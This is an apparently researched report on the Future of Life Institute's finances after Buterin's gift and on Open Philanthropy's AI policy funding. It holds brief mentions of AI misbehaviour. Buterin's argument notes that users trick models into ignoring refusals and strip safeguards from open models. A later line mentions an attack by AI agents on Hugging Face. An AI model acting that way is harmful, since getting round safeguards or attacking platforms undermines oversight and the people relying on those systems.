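Whether this is an endowment depends on how strictly one uses the word. In a donor-restricted endowment, the donor requires the charity to keep the principal invested. A board can also create a "quasi-endowment" itself, and can later reverse that decision and spend everything. Buterin's gift came without conditions, so any endowment made from it would be closer to a quasi-endowment. On the annual tax form, organisations must state whether they hold either type, directly or through a related organisation. Lightcone answered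 no for 2022, and so did the Future of Life Institute (FLI) for 2024, according to Siviq. Yet FLI wrote on an earlier version of its finances page that "our endowment" had covered the gap between income and spending in 2024. On the current page, it uses the looser phrase "funds functioning as an endowment" for 2025.

Lightcone is also paying out much faster than an endowment normally would. Kindora puts Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024. This is more than it held two years earlier, despite some $46 million in grants, so its investments must have done well. A 5% annual draw would be about $8.7 million, but in 2025 Lightcone gave FLI alone the equivalent of 26% of those assets. Without investment gains or new money, it could give that much each year for less than four years.

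FLI may have other reserves, possibly including the $170 million without a listed recipient. If not, its directors have chosen to spend the money down. That would be reasonable for people who think the important decisions about AI will come within a few years, but FLI would soon need other donors, which would make its independence less secure than the word "endowment" implies.

### What outsiders can no longer see

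Before the transfers, one tax return showed how much money FLI's directors controlled. To find the total now, a reader has to add up the returns of several related charities without counting any money twice, and the returns come late. The Future of Life Foundation's return for 2022 reached the tax authority on 17 November 2023, almost eleven months after the year ended.

The returns also give less detail about the purpose of each grant. FLI usually describes what a grant is for, such as research into the consequences of nuclear war. Lightcone describes nearly all of its later grants as charitable work in support of the Future of Life Foundation's mission. These grants include a further $10.75 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If that money also went into a donor-advised fund, the public filings will not connect it with the charities that eventually receive it.

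Moving a reserve into a separate charity is legal and fairly common, and it can protect the money if somebody sues the operating organisation. The loss of information may be only a side effect, but the transfer makes FLI look much poorer on paper than it is. FLI's net assets at the end of 2023 were $1.2 million, about half of what it had held before the gift, while Lightcone probably held well over $100 million.

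### FLI's spending from 2020 to 2025

The transfers also distort FLI's reported yearly spending, because a grant to a related body counts as an expense even if that body only invests the money. When Lightcone returns some of it, FLI records new income, then a second expense when it spends the money. Lightcone had returned about $70 million by the end of 2025. The table separates grants from the cost of FLI's own work, which includes staff, advertising, contractors and administration.

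| Year | Total spending | Grants | Own work and running costs | Large transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.47 million | | | |
| 2021 | $16.1 million | $13.5 million | $2.5 million | $10 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation |
| 2022 | $379.0 million | $372.7 million | $6.3 million | $187.6 million to Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation |
| 2023 | $16.3 million | $9.2 million | $7.1 million | Probably $6.5 million to Lightcone |
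| 2024 | $17.4 million | $7.3 million | $10.1 million | |
| 2025 | $46.2 million | $26.7 million | $19.5 million | |

FLI's spending in 2025 was about fifteen times the $3.0 million it spent in 2018, its highest total before the gift. It was almost a hundred times the 2020 total, but 2020 was a low starting point.

FLI's spending on its own work rose every year, from $2.5 million in 2021 to $19.5 million in 2025. It paid no salaries in 2020, then reported 4 employees for 2021 and 29 for 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) describes a change, beginning in 2021, from a "largely volunteer-run organization" to a significant international one. The expansion was much more gradual than the size of the gift alone would suggest. In the first two years, FLI lost or transferred most of the money and spent less than $9 million on its own activities. The large increase in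 that spending came in 2025, four years after the donation.

### How FLI disclosed the gift

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls Buterin's contribution "major", "unconditional" and "widely-reported" on its finances page, but does not give the amount. Instead, the page gives the number of donations FLI has received since its founding, as do other descriptions of FLI. For example, the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, says FLI is funded by "a wide range of individuals" and cites 1,500 donations up to December 2022.

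This is accurate by number of gifts, but it shows little about where the money comes from. In 2024, donors outside FLI's group of related organisations gave $86,620, or 0.4% of its contributions. In 2025, all donors other than Lightcone together gave about $37,000, or less than 0.1%.

In March 2024 Politico published an article headlined *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, which is cited in *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website about advocacy groups. The headline draws attention to both the enormous sum FLI had received and how few people had heard of it. FLI generally maintains that the gift protects its independence and that Buterin, the donor, has no say in its decisions. This is a good answer to anyone who suspects him of directing FLI, and his later public disagreement with its strategy supports it. But it doesn't address the complaint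 about obscurity, because a legislator who hears from FLI might want to know how much money it has as well as who controls it.

Still, FLI has disclosed too much to be called secretive. It published Buterin's name although the law did not require it to, and its public 2021 tax return lists the $670.5 million in contributions. FLI's accounts are also available on the German parliament's lobby register. The 2025 accounts name Lightcone, list the other related charities and show that one donor provided 99% of the income. The finances page takes its spending table from the same accounts but does not mention Lightcone.

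## What the Future of Life Institute did with the money, and its donor's objection

FLI first used Buterin's gift to fund research, as it had done with Musk's. In 2021 it opened a $25 million grant programme. Its 2015 round had given about $7 million to 37 projects, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI risk. FLI also created fellowships in Buterin's name, which cover tuition, living costs and research expenses for young scientists who study how AI could threaten humanity's survival.

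The fellowships continue but are now a small part of FLI's work. Four people received one in 2024. That year FLI spent $5.3 million on policy research, outreach and advocacy, and nine of the 22 staff listed in the Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* (2026) had policy jobs. In early 2026 it began an advertising campaign that cost more than the whole 2015 research round.

### Lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington

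FLI's longest policy effort concerned the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, in April 2021, sorted AI systems by what people used them for and set strict rules for uses such as hiring. A general-purpose model, like the one behind ChatGPT, has no single use, so the draft would have put most duties on companies that built risky products with such a model and few on the company that trained it. FLI argued that the law should cover the models themselves. The final act, in force since August 2024, covers them and places extra duties on the developers of the most powerful ones.

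FLI says that it "helped shape" the act, which is probably true but hard to measure. Many other groups lobbied on the same question, and the release of ChatGPT in the middle of the negotiations gave every legislator a reason to think about general-purpose models. FLI has kept working on the act since it passed. It runs an online guide to the act and a newsletter on how the EU is implementing it, and one of its policy researchers advises on the technical standards that companies will use to comply.

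In the United States, FLI focused in 2024 on SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. FLI said similar efforts were bound to succeed soon, and California passed a narrower law on frontier AI in 2025.

A second campaign that year, to ban deepfakes, helped the first. FLI and its partners, including the campaign groups Control AI and Encode and the National Organization for Women, wanted to make every company involved in producing a deepfake liable for it. FLI credits the coalition with an "instrumental role" in supporting SB 1047 and in Senate debates over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Faked sexual images are a present harm that voters already understand, and working on them gained FLI allies for a bill about catastrophes that most voters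 had never considered. FLI used the same method on a much larger scale in 2026.

FLI's federal aims have been less ambitious. They include more public money for AI safety research and a stronger version of the government's voluntary guidelines on AI risk, according to InfluenceWatch.

FLI reports spending modest sums on lobbying. Longterm Wiki puts its EU advocacy budget at €446,619 a year, and a separate Longterm Wiki profile lists $360,000 of lobbying. These figures are only rough guides, because neither has a date and the second has no country. Together they come to less than $1 million, whereas FLI spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025. Most policy work, and most of what FLI does to win over the public, falls outside the legal definition of lobbying.

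### Appeals to the public

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). FLI spent $7.1 million on all its own work that year, so the letter cannot have cost much, and it made the organisation famous. But no laboratory paused. Musk signed the letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, within months. Other signatories started AI ventures too, according to Cuthbertson's *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi* (2026), an article for the Independent published in Turkish.

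In late 2025, FLI organised a petition to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would far surpass human abilities, until developers could show that it was safe. This went further than the pause FLI had called for in 2023, which would have ended on a fixed date, because the ban might never end. Hundreds of prominent people signed, including Prince Harry, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. Cuthbertson reports that the industry ignored this appeal as well.

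In February 2026 FLI turned from the companies to voters and launched Protect What's Human, an $8 million advertising campaign. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes one advertisement in which a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and another that praises the hands that built America and ends with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." One of the campaign's supporters is Megan Garcia, who sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot. The parties later settled.

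The wording "regulate AI" has a legal advantage because it names no bill and so is unlikely to count as lobbying. Under an optional formula for charities, even the largest can spend at most $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying, about 3% of what this campaign cost. If the advertisements had asked viewers to support a named bill, a charity using the formula would have owed a heavy tax for running them on anything like this scale.

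The campaign targeted Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. FLI said it chose them because people there already felt the economic effects of AI. All five states also elect a senator in November 2026, which makes their voters unusually important to both parties. FLI is not allowed to support or oppose candidates, but it is allowed to make an issue more important to voters before an election.

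In March 2026 FLI helped launch the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which has 34 principles grouped under five themes, such as keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. It calls for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The organisers deliberately left out representatives of the AI industry, some of whom had signed FLI's earlier appeals.

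*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has endorsements from an unusual mixture of groups, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Individual supporters include Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Max Tegmark, the FLI co-founder who helped coordinate the project, said it was the first time a clear alternative to AI companies' plans had won such broad backing.

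Some of these relationships took time to build. Joe Allen, a critic of AI with ties to Bannon, writes in *TIME Keeps on Slipping into the Future* (2026) that he first met Tegmark in a university car park in Washington about a year before the declaration. Allen spent time with FLI in New Orleans in early 2026, and says Tegmark had "a profound influence" on his work.

It is too early to judge what the 2026 campaigns will achieve. A poll released with the declaration found that 80% of American voters wanted humans to stay in charge of AI and companies to be more accountable. Few people would disagree with either proposition, so the poll shows little about how many would change their vote over the issue. The campaign group Ekō is collecting public signatures through *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), and the coalition behind the declaration plans to deliver it to policymakers and company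 executives. FLI has found allies that researchers worried about superintelligence would not normally have. These allies agree on principles, but legislation would force them to agree on details. For example, a teachers' union and a Christian conservative group may both want protection for children and still disagree about who should enforce it.

### What FLI spent in 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already more than doubled its spending in the year before the advertisements. It divides its $46.2 million of 2025 spending as follows.

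| Type of spending | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | $26.7 million | 58% |
| Contractors and professional fees | $6.5 million | 14% |
| Media and outreach | $5.8 million | 13% |
| Personnel | $5.0 million | 11% |
| Events and travel | $1.7 million | 4% |
| Office and other expenses | $0.5 million | 1% |

FLI therefore spent more on media than on its own staff. Its grants were more than three times as large as in 2024.

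FLI has published the amounts of some grants it approved in 2024. It gave $1.85 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which promotes research and shapes policy, and $1.5 million to the Federation of American Scientists to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, biotechnology and cybersecurity. Encode, which organises young people to press policymakers on AI, received $250,000. FLI also gave $294,160 to the Elders, a group of former world leaders, and $150,000 to Tarbell, which pays journalists to investigate AI companies and their lobbying.

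The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page describes eight grants but doesn't give their amounts. The safe and ethical AI association received another grant for general support, as did CARMA, which researches AI risk and advocates for its findings. The Talos Fellowship received money to help people start careers in European AI policy, much as CSET trained staff for the American government.

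Other grants were meant to reach people who rarely read policy papers. FLI paid for a faith-based initiative in Utah and for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", run by an institute that studies marriage and children. It also funded online videos about AI by HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company.

Some of the people and groups that FLI has funded also support its campaigns. Gordon-Levitt signed the superintelligence petition in the same year that his company received a grant. Encode, another grantee, was a partner in the deepfakes campaign. These payments are relevant to anyone impressed by the breadth of the coalitions, but they do not show that FLI bought anyone's support, since a funder would naturally choose people who already agree with it. The teachers' and actors' unions had reason to worry about AI without a grant, because their members fear for their jobs.

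### Whether the endowment made FLI independent

FLI says that Buterin's gift gives it the independence "to pursue our mission without compromise". It has published criticism of AI companies that would have been awkward for an organisation hoping for grants from them. In 2024 it began to publish the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts assess the safety practices of leading developers. The first edition covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The experts found that none of the companies trying to build AI as capable as humans had an adequate plan for keeping it under control.

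The money probably mattered less to the positions FLI took. Pause AI and ControlAI, which have received no comparable gift, also campaign for strict limits on AI, and both endorsed the 2026 declaration. The 2023 letter cost little, and FLI could have published it with its 2018 budget. But it could not have spent $8 million on advertisements while giving tens of millions to allies without a very large donor. FLI might have found such a donor elsewhere, but most people who are rich enough and interested in AI have ties to the industry. Open Philanthropy, which funded FLI until 2019, worried that year that heavy regulation of AI might be premature, but FLI no longer needed its approval by 2023.

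FLI refuses money from AI companies but still has links to them. Tallinn, one of its five directors, led a large investment in Anthropic in 2021. Another director, Victoria Krakovna, has worked as a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. FLI has still criticised both companies, and it says that all its directors follow the same conflict-of-interest policy.

The stronger criticism is that, now that FLI doesn't depend on donors, its board answers to almost nobody. In 2024, three of FLI's five directors were Tegmark, its president, Aguirre, its executive director, and Tegmark's wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark. In 2025 FLI paid $470,826 in payroll costs for one director and $333,185 in consulting fees to another, according to its audited accounts. Such payments are legal, and FLI disclosed them, but they mean that some directors help oversee an organisation that pays them. FLI has no members who could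 vote the directors out and, while the reserve lasts, no outside funder who could decline to renew a grant.

In January 2023, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that FLI had offered money to a foundation behind Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish news outlet. FLI had sent the foundation a letter saying it intended to make a grant and stating the amount. It later rejected the proposal and paid nothing. FLI argued that its checks had worked, because it had found the problem during due diligence, a funder's investigation before paying.

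Many effective altruists found FLI's first public response defensive and poorly informed about the outlet. Within days, FLI published a fuller statement. It also answered questions in a post on the movement's forum, *FLI FAQ on the rejected grant proposal controversy*. One commenter there still thought that something had gone very wrong. He suspected that due diligence usually settles formalities, such as whether a funder can legally pay the applicant, and he thought it would be strange for FLI to routinely promise applicants specific sums before asking whether the grants were a good idea. Other readers thought that the critics had condemned FLI too quickly.

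Both sides have a point. FLI stopped the grant, but somebody with the authority to promise money had approved a proposal that a brief look at the outlet's articles should have ruled out. A funder with several independent directors might have caught the mistake before the letter went out, though large foundations make bad decisions too. FLI explained itself after forum users demanded answers, so outside criticism had some effect even without a donor behind it. But FLI responded because it cared about its reputation in that community, and a board that cared less could have said nothing.

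### What Buterin objected to

Buterin, who had donated the money, publicly questioned FLI's decisions on 13 March 2026. He wrote that posts online often mentioned his donation and connected him to FLI's policy work, and that he wanted to correct the record. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation* reproduces the opening of his statement. According to Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI policy war chest*, he had already raised his concerns with FLI privately several times.

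Buterin recalls that in 2021 FLI showed him a "comprehensive roadmap" for reducing all the major existential risks, including biological, nuclear and AI risks. It also covered work for peace and what he calls "pro-epistemics", or helping people find out the truth when others are trying to mislead them. He objects that FLI has since made cultural and political action its main method, which he describes as "quite different from the original approach".

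The record supports him on the general direction. Campaigns against AI companies now dominate FLI's public work, and biological risks take up little of its 2024 annual report. But FLI still pursues parts of the roadmap. In April 2024 it took part in conferences in Sierra Leone and Austria on a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons, and representatives of 144 states attended the Austrian one. Its grant to the Federation of American Scientists covers nuclear and biological dangers. Its support for investigative journalism and its campaign against deepfakes also fit the term "pro-epistemics" fairly well. The largest change has been in method, from paying researchers to persuading legislators and voters.

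Buterin objects mainly to the method. He wrote that "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools" can easily have unintended results, cause a backlash, and solve problems in a way that is both authoritarian and fragile.

Buterin gave biosafety as his example. He says FLI's main approach is to build safeguards into AI models and DNA-making machines so that they refuse dangerous requests. He thinks these safeguards are fragile, because users can trick a model into ignoring them, and anyone can download an open-source model and retrain it to remove them. A government that relied on them would then be tempted to ban open-source AI. Buterin fears this could easily lead to helping one trusted company dominate the world and stopping everyone else from catching up. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes his warning that such a policy would "make the rest of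 the world your enemy".

He also pointed out that governments usually exempt their own national security agencies when they restrict a dangerous technology, even though those agencies may be among the main sources of the danger. He cited pathogen leaks from government laboratories as an example.

The first part of this argument is the strongest, since people do regularly get round the safeguards on AI models. The later steps are less certain, because a government that finds refusals unreliable could also screen orders for synthetic DNA or improve its defences against disease, and neither requires a ban on open models. FLI is also unlikely to support giving control to a single trusted company, since it takes no money from AI companies and avoiding concentrated power is one of the declaration's five themes.

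FLI's call to prohibit superintelligence supports Buterin's fear better than the biosafety example does. Somebody would have to enforce the prohibition everywhere, probably by monitoring the largest computing centres, and national security agencies would be the obvious candidates. Before Buterin spoke, critics concerned about competition had already argued that FLI's proposed limits on open-source models would protect the largest companies, because start-ups build on models that others release. Buterin reached the same conclusion out of concern about political power.

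Buterin prefers an approach he calls d/acc, or defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people and giving them away for anyone to use. His examples are air filters, early pandemic detection and computer hardware that is hard to hack. He had recently committed about $40 million to such work, much of it for secure hardware, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026). That is almost as much as FLI's total spending in 2025.

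These tools need no new laws, and a government could not easily turn them against its citizens. They would be useful even if fears about AI proved exaggerated. But they address some dangers better than others. An air filter protects against a virus whether or not someone used AI to design it, but it would not stop a company from building a superintelligence it could not control. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger, and that it could happen within a few years, has a strong reason to try politics as well.

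### FLI's side of the dispute

By Buterin's account, FLI told him that the situation had changed since 2021. It said companies were approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can, and were spending heavily on lobbying that somebody had to counter.

FLI did not immediately answer questions from the news site CoinDesk, which published Malwa's article. But Tegmark and Aguirre make a similar case in their introduction to the 2024 annual report. They argue that competition for profit pushes companies to cut corners on safety, and that voluntary commitments have been inadequate. After a year in which the EU's AI Act came into force and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, they conclude that good regulation requires "persistent, coordinated effort across multiple fronts". On this view, FLI still has the mission that Buterin chose to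 support, but research alone would no longer achieve it.

FLI probably spent tens of millions of dollars in the ways that trouble Buterin, less than the "hundreds of millions of dollars" Malwa describes. That estimate includes grants to allied groups and the 2026 advertisements. From 2021 to 2025 FLI spent about $45.5 million on all of its own work and running costs, and only part of that went on advocacy. Most of the hundreds of millions from the gift was lost or went to related charities and to recipients that the public records do not clearly identify.

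Buterin did not ask for his money back or call on FLI to stop. He said the declaration had "heartened" him because it brought together conservatives, progressives and libertarians, and people from America, Europe and China. He also welcomed FLI's research on how to keep AI from concentrating power, and wished the organisation well. The disagreement is limited, and the two sides share many of the same fears, though some headlines suggested a complete break.

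### What a donor can expect after an unrestricted gift

A donor who makes an unconditional gift has very little legal control over how the charity spends it. The charity must use the money for its charitable purposes, and FLI's purpose of steering technology away from extreme risks is broad enough to include both DNA research and television advertising. A roadmap describes an organisation's plans at the time, and is binding only if the donor makes it a condition of the gift.

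Buterin expected the gift to be worth $25 million at most, so he had little reason to set conditions on it. A presentation of FLI's plans might have been enough. By his estimate, the coins raised at least 20 times that amount. Neither side appears to have planned for this, although it gave FLI a reserve large enough to pay for a different strategy rather than just add to its budget.

A donor can still fairly expect more than the law requires. The charity should describe its plans honestly when it asks for money. If it changes its strategy, it should tell the donor why, and it should not let people think that he approves of the new one. FLI seems to have met most of this standard. It listened to Buterin's objections in private, gave him a reason, and says publicly that he has no part in its decisions. But it still awards fellowships in his name, which makes it harder for the public to separate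 him from the organisation.

It would be less reasonable for a donor to expect a veto. If FLI had changed course because Buterin disliked its campaigns, its claim that he has no influence would have been false. His objection is the best evidence that the gift made FLI independent of him. A charity that needed another grant from its largest donor would have had to take private warnings much more seriously. FLI heard Buterin's warnings and then spent $8 million on the kind of campaign he was warning about.

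Donors who want more influence can restrict a gift to certain kinds of work or pay it in instalments, but both options have drawbacks. If Buterin had restricted his 2021 gift to research, FLI could not have responded when ChatGPT brought AI into politics. Paying in instalments would have given him the kind of power over FLI that Open Philanthropy had over its grantees, and he would have shared responsibility for what FLI did with the money.

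Buterin kept more influence over the other half of the coins. CryptoRelief, the Indian Covid fund that received them, spent part of the proceeds on medical infrastructure in India and passed another part to Balvi, his own research initiative.

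## Open Philanthropy's money in Washington: fellowships, RAND and advocacy groups

Moskovitz and Tuna usually fund policy work in grants of a year or two, so their grantees have to keep asking for more, whereas Buterin gave FLI its money once and could afterwards only object to how FLI spent it. After founding CSET, Open Philanthropy paid for technology experts to work in Congress, gave money to the RAND Corporation and later funded groups that campaign for particular policies. Politico investigated this spending in two reports in late 2023, which started much of the public argument about AI safety money.

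### How much went to policy

Open Philanthropy's annual reports don't give a yearly total for policy spending. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, put technical safety research at about $50 million for 2024 but gave no total for governance, the foundation's word for policy work and the research behind it. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) revised the technical figure to $46 million and reported $157 million for 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Yearly totals for policy have to be added up from individual grants, so they are minimums.

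Muehlhauser listed all 37 grants that the foundation made from 2015 to 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. He sorted them by the share that went to governance, but called these shares "just guesses". The table combines his list with the policy grants whose year and amount are known. Blanks are missing figures, not zeros.

| Year | Grants with some governance aim | Over 90% governance | Known amounts for policy |
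|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | Under $0.42 million (FLI) |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | $10.5 to $27 million (OpenAI) |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | $55 million (CSET) |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | |
| 2021 | | | $46.9 million (CSET) |
| 2022 | | | $2.9 million (Horizon fellowships) |
| 2023 | | | $17.3 million (Horizon, RAND) |
| 2024 | | | $1.0 million (GovAI) |
| 2025 | | | $11.5 million (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) |

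The table counts each grant in full in the year it began, so 2019 looks very large even though CSET had five years to spend the money. The 2024 figure is too low because Open Philanthropy also supported RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that year. The amount of the think tank's two-year 2025 grant comes from Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. A further $11.9 million went to RAND and three advocacy groups in 2024 or 2025. The available figure for 2026 covers all causes. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reported that the foundation was on track to give away $2 billion. Berger had warned in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year.

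Even by this incomplete count, policy was a substantial part of the foundation's work on AI risk. The known policy grants from 2019 to 2023 total about $122 million. If the two counts cover the same grants, that is more than a third of the $330 million that Campos and Schiff counted for all of the foundation's work on extreme AI risk by 2023. CSET received about 70% of the known policy money from 2019 to 2025.

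The split between policy and technical research is partly arbitrary. Muehlhauser thought that between 35% and 90% of the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 supported governance, so $16.5 million of it could be counted either way. In 2024 the technical team spent about $25 million on tests of what AI systems can do, and the American and British governments use some of those tests to judge whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or cause a pandemic. The governance team funds Epoch AI, which measures technical progress. Redwood Research, a technical group, received $36 million in November 2025. The next summer OpenAI brought it in to analyse an attack by AI agents on the developer platform Hugging Face. Berger told Smith that regulators might one day hire people from such organisations.

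Open Philanthropy's database also leaves out most of the grants it advises on for other donors. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. Berger said he might retire the database because it almost duplicated the one Good Ventures keeps.

### From programme officer to Good Ventures

Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz chose not to hire foundation staff for Good Ventures. Instead, they worked with GiveWell to build a separate organisation that could also research grants for other donors. The people who research an AI policy grant therefore work for a different organisation from the one that funds it.

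A grant begins when a programme officer finds an organisation worth funding or an organisation applies. The governance team opened its first call for proposals in 2024, covering six subject areas. A later call asked for expressions of interest by January 2026 and offered most applicants between $200,000 and $2 million a year for one or two years, according to a summary in *Request for Proposals*. The officer investigates and makes a recommendation, as Muehlhauser did for CSET and Trevor Levin of the governance team did for a later gift to RAND. Staff also record predictions of what a grant will achieve and check them afterwards. Once the foundation approves a grant, it sends the recommendation to Good Ventures or to the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, which legally makes the payment.

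Tuna chairs the organisation that recommends the grants, and she and her husband control most of the money. Forbes India reports that she doesn't usually talk to grantees and regards the choice of causes as the most important decision a philanthropist makes. She and Berger take a walk every week to discuss strategy and how fast to spend. In March 2025 Berger said it was an open question whether to advise Good Ventures to spend "significantly faster" on AI risks. Tuna and her husband would make the final decision.

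The donors therefore influence grants mainly through the budget, the pace and the list of acceptable subjects, which Good Ventures shortened in 2024 when it withdrew from several areas. They don't need to intervene in each grant, because a programme officer who wants a recommendation accepted already knows roughly what the couple supports. Tuna has publicly compared AI to nuclear energy, which she thinks America regulated "out of existence" after early accidents that more thoughtful rules could have prevented.

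### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico's first report, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, called it a non-profit that Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon has also received millions through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a sponsor of donor-advised funds that FLI also used, so outsiders cannot easily tell who gave that money.

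The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows Horizon to pay its fellows' salaries while they work for the government. Buchanan moved from CSET to the White House under the same law. Georgetown was reimbursed for Buchanan, but Horizon covers its fellows' salaries, so a senator can have an AI specialist at a donor's expense.

The founders first ran the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they had their own legal entity. Mike Levine, the foundation's spokesman, said that the foundation played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows even then. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director and a former CSET researcher, said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct anyone to a particular congressional office. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 which said that the fellowship would consider people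 who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophes. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. These statements are compatible, because a fellowship that doesn't test for belief will still attract many believers if they are the people most likely to hear about it and want the job.

By October 2023, the three senators leading on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, as did the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was then promoting a plan to license advanced AI, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. The Washington Examiner later counted nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices that had taken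 a fellow, and found fellows at the conservative Heritage Foundation too.

The fellows' influence is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy wrote on a web page that they would help with "drafting legislation", and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. The offices mostly described them as junior. Senator Martin Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Senator Todd Young's spokesperson said his fellow had little to do with AI policy. The fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, and the committee later hired that person full-time.

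The fellows' policy work is somewhat easier to trace on chip exports. In its profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Horizon credits her with work "supporting export controls", and another fellow researched the controls at the agency that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls, and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

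Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought using Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that seemed independent.

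In its defence, Horizon says that Congress badly lacks people who understand technology, and that offices without them depend on corporate lobbyists. Zwetsloot said he hoped for a time when such fellowships were "no longer necessary". He and Levine also pointed to TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which fund fellows too. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) recounts a closer precedent, in which former Google head Eric Schmidt's philanthropic initiative indirectly paid staff at the White House science office while he was heavily invested in AI.

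A common practice can still be a bad one, but Stretton's rule would be severe here. Open Philanthropy takes an interest in nearly all of AI policy, so the fellows it funds could not work on the subject they know. The full disclosure Skaggs demands would restrict fellows much less, and it would let the senator's staff know who paid for the advice. It would not help an office that has no other expert to check the fellow's advice against.

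### RAND and President Biden's AI order

RAND is much older and larger than Horizon, and government agencies have long relied on its research. Matheny, CSET's founding director, became its president in July 2022, according to his official *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. He also had discretion over a later $6 million grant, which he assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, according to the Open Philanthropy database. The three grants total $21.5 million, not counting a further grant from July 2024.

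Open Philanthropy let Matheny, RAND's president, decide how to use the gift, so it was relying on his judgment, as it had at CSET. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said that "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. Such rules can stop a donor from changing a study's conclusions, but they have less to do with which studies RAND undertakes. Open Philanthropy had left that choice to Matheny, whose priorities it knew well.

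The two 2023 gifts came as Washington was starting to write AI policy. That April Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He said he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that readers should keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final. In September Alstott testified to a Senate panel. Matheny recommended licensing to a House committee and in the Washington Post.

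On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Section 4 directed a federal standards agency to develop safety standards and required companies that built the most powerful models to report on their training and safety test results. The Washington Examiner reports that days earlier, Matheny had told an internal RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a coming White House action. CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site that retold the story, adds that an employee raised concerns at an all-staff meeting that month that the link to Open Philanthropy could hurt RAND's reputation for objectivity.

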